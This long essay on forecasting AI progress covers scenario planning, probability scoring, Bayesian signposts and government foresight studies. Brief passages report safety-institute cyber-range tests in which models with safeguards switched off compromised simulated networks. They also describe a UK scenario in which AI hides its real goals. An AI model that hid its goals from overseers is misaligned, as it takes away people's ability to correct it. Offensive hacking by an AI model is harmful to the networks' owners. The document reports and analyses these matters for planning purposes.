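Berti and colleagues aren't convinced by Schaeffer's team. They object to giving a model partial credit for each correct digit. A model that answers 2,724 when asked to add 4,237 and 5,487 gets most of the credit, because only one digit is wrong, but the correct sum is 9,724, so it is out by 7,000. They also object to how strictly the team defined a jump. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get 8.5 on the team's measure, and a jump required more than 100. Berti and colleagues also describe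 a study in which jumps remained even under smoother measures, including the Brier score.

Later experiments partly explain both results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared small models of the same size that differed only in their random starting values, with 200 to 250 models of each size for some tasks. Near the size at which an ability appears, some runs learned it and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly as the models got bigger, so a single run can show a real jump even though the odds of success are changing gradually. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same randomness during training. An ability appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier words to attend to.

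The jumps disappear when researchers pool many models. Sun and Wang compared thousands on twelve tests and found no sharp transition on any of the tests.

These experiments used small models. A company usually trains its largest model only once, so it can't count how many of 200 runs succeed. A forecaster should therefore give the odds that the next model will have a particular ability, rather than predict when the ability will arrive. Even the odds are hard to estimate, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting performance on particular tasks as a challenge, no matter how carefully researchers choose the measure.

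### The surprises of 2026

Breaking into a company's computer network is also pass-or-fail and takes many steps. If it takes 30 steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. That rises to 40% if each step works 97% of the time, and to 86% at 99.5%.

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models' hacking ability on simulated networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to compromise a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, anyone tracking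 only the success rate would have seen it go from zero to 100% between models. The number of steps completed might have given more warning.

Mathematics had a similar year. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. In November, AI produced proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, a relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called the VP ≠ VNP proof the year's most important result in his field so far.

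The table sets what people had said beforehand against what happened. The survey is AI Digest's, from around the start of 2025.

| Subject | Method | Said beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Survey | 40% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2025 | 40.7%, then proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 |
| Hacking | Survey | 62% on the Cybench test by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| Hacking | Scenario (*AI 2027*, April 2025) | A leading company has an expert AI hacker in January 2027 | Anthropic announced one in April 2026 |
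| Task length, end of 2026 | Trend since 2019 | Just under 20 hours | About 40 hours in November |
| Task length, end of 2026 | Forecast (Cotra, January 2026) | 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 | About 40 hours in November |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Scenario (*AI 2027*) | About 120 hours | Roughly 8 hours in November |
| Speed-up from AI in 2026 | Forecast (Ryan Greenblatt) | 1.15 to 1.3 times | METR put Anthropic's progress at about 1.9 times its old rate, mostly because of AI |
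| Speed-up from AI by November 2026 | AI Futures Project's model | Less than a 4% chance of what METR found | As above |
| Speed of software research, end of 2026 | Scenario (*AI 2027*) | 1.9 times | Perhaps 2.4 times in November |

The survey's accurate forecast for FrontierMath didn't help anyone foresee the proofs, because nobody knew what score on a test of problems with known answers would correspond to solving an open one. The survey also had no questions about open conjectures or whole networks.

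Respondents would have forecast Cybench scores more accurately if they had relied more on the trend. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that many based their forecasts on how hard the test looked instead of extending past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because they might attract scrutiny.

*AI 2027* predicted the speed of AI research better than individual forecasts or its authors' later model, but did worst on task length. The AI it predicted with expert hacking skills arrived nine months early, and the effects outside the laboratory were abrupt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview.

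### When AI does AI research

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will speed up its own development so much that every current trend line becomes useless. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that in some economic models, automating AI research produces many years of progress in months.

A simple calculation illustrates the disagreement. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling the quality of the software also doubles the labour available to improve it. Good ideas get harder to find, so suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the last. With twice the labour, each doubling takes k ÷ 2 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates if k is below 2.

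Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the amount of computing power is fixed, progress in Cotra's model grows with the square root of labour, so doubling the labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast. Progress then accelerates only if k is below 1.41.

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (k) | Time per doubling if only labour matters | Time per doubling if compute is fixed |
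|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40% shorter each time | 15% shorter each time |
| 1.6 | 20% shorter each time | 13% longer each time |
| 2.2 | 10% longer each time | 56% longer each time |

If k is 1.6, whether AI research keeps accelerating or gradually slows down depends entirely on how much experiments limit it. In reality, the supply of chips is still growing, which speeds up research, and people still do part of the work, which weakens the feedback.

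Kwa, who helped create METR's time-horizon measure, makes a related argument about programming, though he says others at METR disagree. If researchers spend half their time coding and can't do without the other half, even instant coding can only double what they achieve. Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Nobody thinks the company's models are improving 45 times as fast, so either most of that code must be worth much less than the code people used to write by hand, or something else must be holding research back.

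The best evidence that feedback has begun is METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI is adding about 0.7 times the earlier rate of progress (80% of the extra 0.9).

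When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Google DeepMind's index was still rising at a steady rate in October.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that METR read the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also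 distrusts the surveys in which Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up. In a May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) criticised one for its small sample and framing.

Mowshowitz points out that someone who saw only the public models could conclude that the trend jumped once at Mythos and then continued at its earlier slope. The newest internal models indicate that the slope became steeper. Governments and independent forecasters normally see only the public models, so they will probably recognise the next change of slope later than the companies do.

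A doubled rate of progress doesn't yet settle the argument about feedback. If the rate stays at 1.9 through 2027, AI's help is only keeping up with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cotra thinks the acceleration could instead compound very rapidly, in which case next year's rate should be well above this year's. By AI Impacts' measure, Anthropic's extra progress so far is a jump of 0.9 years, less than a tenth of the smallest jump the group would have counted.

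### Why "the scenarios foresaw it" proves little

A large enough set of scenarios will nearly always contain something close to what happens. If a reader would accept each scenario as a match for 30% of possible futures, and the matches are independent, five scenarios will cover 83% of futures (1 − 0.7⁵). The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios range from a plateau to a take-off, and it is hard to think of a future for AI that resembles none of them.

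People also remember successful scenarios better than failed ones. Shell's planners are famous for anticipating the 1973 oil shock, but far fewer people have heard of the scenario that led the company into nuclear reactors. Nobody keeps a list of all the scenarios that organisations have written, so we don't know what share of them came close.

Trend extrapolators can also make their record look better by choosing the curve after the event. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of the linear or exponential trends that AI Impacts normally used, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola that British warship sizes had been following. Someone could therefore claim that extrapolation would have predicted the ship. But extending the same hyperbola gives infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, within about a decade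 of the *Great Eastern*. In fact, the *Great Eastern* never filled its holds, and nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years.

### What a fair score would need

Planners would first have to write down in advance what would count as each scenario coming true. An outsider could check a statement like "By December 2026, a model completes the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network without help," whereas "AI transforms cybersecurity" could fit almost anything. Each scenario would need several such checkable statements and a rule for how many must hold.

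The score would also have to penalise width and compare the planner with a baseline, such as a trend line with an error range, a historical frequency or the average guess of a group of outsiders. One formula does both:

score = log₂(p ÷ b)

Here p is the probability the planner gave to what happened, and b is its baseline probability. A vague scenario earns little because its baseline probability is already high. As with the Brier score, planners do best on average by reporting what they believe. The odds in these examples are invented.

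| Claim | Baseline | Planner | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models will keep improving this year | 95% | 99% | +0.06 | −2.3 |
| An AI will beat the hardest network this year | 5% | 30% | +2.6 | −0.4 |
| AI will cause a serious crisis somewhere | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities in a full set of scenarios would have to add up to 100%, including a share for "none of these". Adding a sixth scenario to cover more futures would then take probability away from the other five.

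Many planners refuse to give probabilities, but an organiser could still test their scenarios blind. The organiser would file the planner's set alongside three decoy sets, written in the same week by people with no special knowledge. Years later, judges who didn't know who wrote each set would pick the one closest to what happened. By chance alone, the planner would win a quarter of the time, and would win at least 10 out of 20 such contests only about 1.4% of the time. Because the organiser would file every set at the start, nobody could leave out the failures.

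## Procedures that join scenarios to probabilities

Tetlock's exercises on Canada and Japan showed that imagining scenarios can distort people's probability estimates. He later proposed using scenarios to help people decide what to forecast. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) set out the idea in *A Better Crystal Ball*, a *Foreign Affairs* article about American national security.

They think a set of scenarios covers too much for a government to know what to prepare for, while a single forecast covers too little to guide policy. A good forecaster can estimate the chance that a clash with the Chinese navy will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year. But a president wants to know how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, and nobody can define "threaten" or "interests" precisely enough to forecast that.

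### Question clusters

Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate their proposal with four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. China dominates the world, leads in Asia and some other regions, stagnates, or falls into a crisis that threatens its existence. For each scenario, analysts would write a cluster of short-range questions whose answers help show whether that future is approaching. Scoblic and Tetlock suggested three for "Triumphant China":

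- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea that Taiwan holds, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10% in 2023?
- When will China's international television network have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster?

Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test": someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes. The test is easy to fail. In the same article, Scoblic and Tetlock report a 68% chance that a Covid-19 vaccine would be widely available by 31 March 2021. By then Americans had received about 150 million doses, but most states had not opened vaccination to every adult, so the answer depends on what "widely available" means.

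Intelligence agencies have kept lists of warning signs since the 1960s. Forecasts improve on such lists because a government doesn't have to wait for a listed event to happen. If forecasters raise their estimate of the chance that China will take Itu Aba from 10% to 20%, the US Navy learns something useful immediately.

Analysts can still choose the wrong signs to watch. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats were often bad at judging which events would turn out to be historic. Axios' *A new science of prediction* gives the example of the gene-editing method CRISPR, which journalists ignored when the original paper came out in 2012. To address this problem, Scoblic and Tetlock recommend varying the questions in each cluster so that no single one counts for too much.

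Two of the three questions about China now have answers. Taiwan still held the island at the end of 2020, and China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023. The second answer provides almost no evidence, because Chinese growth had not exceeded 10% since 2010 and a "no" was very likely in all four scenarios. The question about television could mislead. In March 2025 the Trump administration took most of Voice of America off the air, so the Chinese network could overtake it without gaining viewers. These were quick examples in a magazine, but an analyst writing a real cluster could easily make the same mistakes.

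### From a signpost to a scenario

Scoblic and Tetlock say that if all the forecasts in a cluster move the same way, the government may want to adjust its strategy, but they don't say by how much. Planners who are willing to put numbers on their scenarios can calculate an answer with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities.

Suppose a team has three scenarios for AI progress, and its signpost is that METR reports by September 2027 a model with a time horizon of one month of work. The probabilities here are invented.

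| Scenario | Probability before | Chance of the signpost in this scenario | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Steady progress | 50% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 37.5% |
| Stalled progress | 20% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.5% |

The products add up to 0.40, the overall chance of seeing the signpost. Dividing each product by 0.40 gives the last column. If September passes without the signpost, the same calculation with 0.2, 0.7 and 0.95 gives 10% for fast progress, 58% for steady and 32% for stalled.

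The team can also update before September. Its own figures imply a 40% chance of the signpost. If outside forecasters put the chance at 70% and the team trusts them, the probability of fast progress becomes 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. This assumes that whatever convinced the forecasters affects the scenarios only through the signpost. The team also learns from the gap between 40% and 70% that the forecasters disagree with some of its assumptions.

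A second signpost with the same three likelihoods would raise the probability of fast progress from 60% to 81%, but only if the two signposts are independent within each scenario. If the second signpost is a high score on Epoch AI's index, the same models may have produced both results, in which case the team would be counting much of its evidence twice. A signpost that completely duplicates the first should leave the probability at 60%.

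Bayes' theorem also can't raise the probability of a scenario that the team left out, since a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the likelihood. The team needs a fourth row for "none of these", even though it will struggle to say how likely the signpost would be in that case. This kind of updating can at least shift belief from one scenario to another, whereas stretching a dated scenario to match the pace observed so far changes only the dates.

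### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

In 2026 RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus turned the idea into a full procedure. Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman describe it in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. It has five steps:

1. The project team and the officials it serves agree on a strategic question, a timetable and who will use the results.
2. The team writes scenarios, breaks them down into drivers and signals, and turns the signals into questions that forecasters can answer.
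3. The team arranges the questions on a map that shows which signal and driver each belongs to, and decides which questions matter most.
4. As forecasts come in, the team feeds the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising result sends the team back to check its breakdown.
5. The team briefs the officials at a point in their planning cycle when they can use the results, then starts again.

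The first step exists because researchers tend to pick questions that interest other researchers. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*, the economist Ezra Karger urges researchers to begin with what policymakers care about.

The second step is the most laborious. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes the levels. A driver directly influences the strategic question, a sub-driver is one part of a driver, and signals lead to the forecasting questions. An invented example for AI might look like this:

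| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic question | How soon could AI do most AI research? |
| Driver | Computing power for experiments |
| Sub-driver | Electricity for data centres |
| Signal | Size of the largest AI data centre |
| Forecasting question | Will any AI data centre draw more than 5 gigawatts before 1 January 2029? |

The last question is easy to check, but its answer is weak evidence about the first, because a company could build the data centre and use it to serve customers rather than to run experiments. The procedure therefore includes a measure of how much the team would learn from the answer to each question about what it wants to know.

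The fourth and fifth steps need people to keep forecasting for years. The group behind the procedure, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has since closed. Its archive holds 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, with scores for 298 of its 409 questions. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) says that organisations often set up foresight offices with much publicity and then neglect them. In Popper's view, the offices that survive are those that get the rest of the organisation to ask for their work.

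### What a question is worth

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock and Karger work, developed the measure while studying AI risk. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that were each at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions.

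Each interview produces a conditional tree, a chain of events with a number on each link showing how much that event changes the final probability. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that someone has had a vaccine halves the chance that they are infected, and then learning that they were exposed multiplies it by 3.5. A 4% chance would fall to 2% and then rise to 7%.

A question's "value of information" is how much its answer would change the probability of the final outcome, averaged over the possible answers. Let p be the current probability of that outcome, c the chance that the answer is yes, and q₁ and q₀ the probabilities of the outcome after a yes and after a no.

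- value = c × D(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(q₀, p)
- D(q, p) = q × log₂(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the answer leaves the probability unchanged. The most valuable question would reveal the final outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of that maximum. When p is 10%, the maximum is 0.469 bits. Three invented questions about a disaster with a 10% chance show how the measure works.

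| Chance of yes | Risk after yes | Risk after no | Value in bits | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.064 | 14% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 0.026 | 5.5% |
| 95% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 0.002 | 0.4% |

The second question would change minds far more than the first if the answer were yes, but it probably won't be. The answer to the third is almost certain. A valuable question must be both important and open, and Wack's followers look for the same two qualities in a critical uncertainty. Applying the same calculation to the three scenarios in the earlier example gives the AI signpost a score of 17%.

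Eight superforecasters rated 13 of the interview questions and ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.3%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, about OpenAI announcing that it had solved the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence.

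The comparison favored the interviews, because people on forecasting websites didn't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction. The superforecasters also made some of their estimates in under a minute. They were guessing how their own opinions would change, and nobody can check those guesses until the questions start to resolve in 2030. Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the uncertainty.

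Turning an expert's idea into a checkable question can also change its meaning. One expert's idea was the development of an advanced AI that plans and is strategically aware, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defined it. The final question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% sure such an AI existed. A clairvoyant could answer that question, but the answer depends partly on Carlsmith's judgment.

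It can even be unclear whether an event should raise or lower an estimate of risk. One question was about AI systems taking over administrative decisions on a large scale by 2030, for instance by keeping 5% of a country's voters from taking part in a national election. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if this happened as if it didn't, though only four to six of them answered. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related study of 22 people, split between a group who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and a group who put it at 0.12%. The more worried group said that warning shots that killed many people would lower their estimate, mostly because governments would take the danger more seriously.

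### Robust decision making

Some planners prefer to avoid these probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests whatever happens, rather than what the future will bring (Urenio Watch, *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis*, 2006). In their method, robust decision making, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails.

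A small invented example shows the steps. A government has independent experts test the leading AI models once a year. It counts this policy as a failure if the models' time horizon grows more than tenfold before the next results arrive. Nobody knows the doubling time, which could be anywhere from 2 to 12 months, or how late the results will be, which could be up to 6 months. Tenfold growth takes 3.32 doublings, so the policy fails whenever

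doubling time < (12 + delay) ÷ 3.32

A computer simulates the policy in 1,000 futures spread evenly over these ranges. The policy fails in about 250 of them, all with short doubling times. Yearly tests fail when the doubling time is under 3.6 months if results come instantly, or under 5.4 months if results come six months late. The analyst then tries testing twice a year, which fails in about 70 futures.

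The government can now discuss whether the extra tests are worth their cost without first agreeing on how fast AI will improve. It also knows to watch the doubling time. The recent figure of about 3.6 months is on the edge of failure even with no delay.

Real problems have many more unknowns, so analysts use a search program to find the combinations that cause most of the failures, a step called scenario discovery. RAND says that computers have made both techniques possible since the 1990s. This reverses Shell's order, because analysts derive their scenarios from the policy's failures instead of writing the scenarios first.

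Officials could easily misread the 250 failures out of 1,000 as a 25% probability. If the analyst had let the doubling time go up to 24 months, there would have been only about 110 failures, with no change in the world or the policy. Choosing the ranges therefore requires some judgement about what is likely. The search also can't find failures that the model leaves out, such as, in this example, a company hiding its best AI system from the testers.

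Popper argues that prediction fails when governments need it most, because they have many options, the systems are complex and experts disagree about what the data mean. He also thinks official scenarios can become difficult to change. The US military services have to negotiate and approve a shared set of planning scenarios, and afterwards nobody wants to reopen the argument. An analyst with a computer model can run new futures without anyone's approval, but officials may trust a model less if they don't understand what is in it.

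### Do probabilities make planners ignore unlikely futures?

*Foresight*, a journal for professional forecasters, reprinted *A Better Crystal Ball* in 2021 and published six commentaries on it. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) reported that several commentators doubted the two methods could be combined under deep uncertainty, because people may be unable to put numbers on it, but they stood by the proposal.

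The proposal partly avoids the objection, because forecasters give probabilities for questions about an island or a growth rate, not for the whole "Triumphant China" scenario. But a government still has to decide what those forecasts imply about the scenarios. It can do this with explicit probabilities, as in the table of AI scenarios, or by intuition, in which case nobody can check its reasoning.

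Officials may treat a small probability as zero. After the update in the earlier example, the stalled scenario has a 2.5% chance, and a busy minister would probably stop reading about it. That could be a mistake, because a $1 billion precaution that would save $100 billion in a stall saves $2.5 billion on average, more than it costs. A minister who looks only at the ranking of the scenarios will miss this.

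The probability assigned to a scenario can also be wrong. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is that in the summer they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A planner who ignored everything below 10% would have ignored that possibility.

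Popper adds that information loses its caveats as it moves up an organisation. Junior analysts know which sources are weak, but their superiors see only a summary, and a probability can hide the weaknesses as effectively as any other summary. An official who reads "30%" can't tell whether it comes from thousands of past cases or from a casual guess. It would help to give a range and a sentence on where it came from.

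Climate scientists had this argument twenty years earlier, after the IPCC published 40 scenarios in 2000 for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to say which were likelier. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers can't weigh a danger without some idea of its probability, and that if experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on choices people have not yet made, so nobody could estimate their probability from repeated observations. They feared that people would mistake experts' guesses for knowledge.

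*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared four generations of such scenarios with actual emissions since 1990. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry had stayed close to the medium scenarios in each set. This gives Schneider weak support. Readers who gave the middle more weight than the extremes would have done well so far, but the scenarios run to 2100 and only 28 years had passed. The world total also combines two departures from the middle, since richer countries followed something like the sustainability stories while the rest of the world was closer to the stories of rapid growth and regional competition.

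The same record shows the risk of updating quickly. Emissions grew fast from 1999 to 2012, and in 2007 some researchers argued that they were outpacing the scenarios most dependent on fossil fuels. A planner who treated those years as a signpost would have moved towards the most alarming scenarios. Growth then slowed, and by 2018 emissions were back near the medium scenarios. To avoid this mistake, a planner has to estimate how often such a burst would also occur in a medium scenario. If it would occur half the time, the likelihood in the table should be 0.5, and the burst is only modest evidence for a high scenario.

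### RAND's papers on games and intelligence

RAND has also proposed adding forecasts to methods that agencies already use. Society Speaks' *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026) summarises an April paper on how forecasting could improve decisions, learning and strategic assessment when American defence organisations run games. For example, players could show how a government might handle a rogue AI, while forecasters estimate the chance of facing one.

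Some people in the field want to keep wargames separate from forecasting. *The Use and Abuse of War Games* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a *Naval War College Review* article in which Charles Edward Gehrke argues that people have judged games as forecasts for over a century and been repeatedly disappointed, because players can learn from games to recognise threats but can't use them to predict which will arrive. His argument still allows combining games with forecasters' probabilities, but it is a good reason to keep those probabilities separate from the game's result.

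Stebbins and colleagues present forecasting in intelligence work as a supporting discipline that would "complement and enhance, not replace" scenario planning, red teams and other established techniques. An analyst comparing explanations for a troop build-up, for example, could keep the usual grid of evidence and add a probability for each explanation. Analysts are more likely to accept this than a new procedure, but it also leaves them free to omit the probabilities.

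According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND review from March found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power were all moving towards earlier dates for artificial general intelligence, many of them in the 2030s. The review also called the infrastructure for such forecasting immature.

### Which procedures have been tested

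Most of these procedures are still proposals. Only some of their parts have a record against real events.

| Procedure | Evidence from outcomes |
|---|---|
| Short-range probability forecasts | Tested on a very large number of questions |
| Emissions scenarios without probabilities | Checked up to 2018; the medium ones fit best |
| Conditional trees | Forecasters rated the questions; no outcomes before 2030 |
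| Question clusters | Proposed |
| Integrated Strategic Forecasting | Proposed |
| Forecasts in wargames and intelligence analysis | Proposed as a combination |
| Robust decision making | Makes no forecast to score; a test would have to compare the results of decisions |

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* adds to the evidence for the first row. It reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were biased in some areas with serious consequences.

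AI may also make the signposts cheap to maintain. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports a July finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI forecasters were statistically tied with skilled human forecasters. Alexander points out that hiring superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A small team could have an AI update a hundred signposts every morning.

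But the procedures also need conditional forecasts. The 0.8, 0.3 and 0.05 in the table of AI scenarios are conditional: each gives the chance of the signpost if a particular scenario is true. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement and still rate top superforecasters higher. Anyone using AI forecasters to anticipate transformative AI would therefore rely on them for a kind of question they answer less well, in a field where forecasters have a poor record.

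Officials choosing a policy need a forecast of what the policy would cause, which is harder still to make. Suppose forecasters say that a serious AI accident in 2028 is more likely if governments pass a strict law in 2027. They could be right even if the law has no effect on accidents, because the alarming events that led to it could also be signs of accidents to come. Researchers can't rerun 2027 without the law, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, where it can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results.

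The last step is getting officials to use the forecasts. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers had essentially ignored two forecasting efforts, including a tournament run for the Director of National Intelligence.

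## How AI governance bodies use the two methods, and how they could combine them

Policymakers can easily ignore a forecast when none of their decisions depends on it. Governments and international bodies have published several large studies of where AI is heading, but most of these studies do not give probabilities or identify any question that should be decided by the findings.

### The OECD's four paths to 2030

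*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In these scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper concludes that the evidence can't rule out any of the four, and it assigns them no probabilities.

Hobbs and colleagues worked mainly from research and interviews with experts, but they also extrapolated METR's time horizon separately for each scenario. On software tasks, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. In "Progress Stalls" it doubles once more and then stops growing. In "Progress Slows" each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, in "Progress Continues" the doubling time stays at seven months, and in "Progress Accelerates" each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They call that 10% "relatively arbitrary"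 and show how much the arrival date depends on it. The AI in their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% quicker than the last, in 2034 if it were 3% quicker, and in 2037 if the doubling time stayed constant.

Readers can already check the early part of these curves, which start from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes in August 2025. METR's newer set of tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, so the last column starts from that higher figure.

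| Scenario | Horizon in November 2026 | With METR's newer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 4.6 hours | 7 hours |
| Progress Slows | 8.4 hours | 13 hours |
| Progress Continues | 10 hours | 16 hours |
| Progress Accelerates | 11 hours | 17 hours |
| METR's estimate | | about 40 hours |

Actual progress on software was faster than in all four scenarios. The curves spread far apart by 2030, but they all begin with a doubling time of seven months, roughly the average since 2019. A fifth curve with a doubling time of four months, close to the rate since 2024, would have given 48 hours. Hobbs and colleagues describe their projections as illustrative, and software was only one of seven kinds of task they extrapolated, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars. Still, a government that treated "Progress Accelerates" as the fastest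 case it had to plan for would have been wrong about software within a year of publication.

The same four scenarios soon appeared in the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science written for governments, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. This helps countries with different politics to accept the report, but it also means no decision depends directly on the scenarios.

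The missing step is to test policy options against the scenarios, and the OECD already has a list of options to use. An OECD expert group (2024) identified 66 policy options for AI, along with 21 possible benefits and 38 risks. Testing every option against all four scenarios would take 264 judgements and would show governments which options still make sense if progress stalls.

### Britain's scenarios and its trend lines

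Britain uses both methods, in different offices. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios built from six critical uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how far countries cooperate. The office used the same approach for its first set, in 2023, when five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by removing inconsistent ones, much as the Centre for Future Generations did, and experts voted for the final five.

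In the new set, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" have almost the same AI, which improves slowly. But in "Open Frontier" the best downloadable models nearly match the proprietary ones, so cheap services and cyberattacks spread much further. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" also share one level of technology and differ mainly in how many people lose their jobs. Comparing the scenarios in each pair reminds officials that even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would leave much of its effect on the country uncertain. In "Take-Off", AI surpasses experts at nearly everything and hides its real goals.

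The scenarios come without estimates of their likelihood. They also leave out any action by the British government, so that departments can add their own policies and see how each one fares. The health department did this but kept only the three scenarios with advanced AI, because it thought the real question was how the health system would use it. For planning purposes, this choice was a forecast, since it treated slow progress as unlikely enough to leave out, without the department having to estimate its probability.

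The office used METR's data as one source among many, and its figures are not very consistent. It reports that the time horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling every three months, but in an annex it gives the doubling time as about seven months. Starting from 12 hours, the time horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one.

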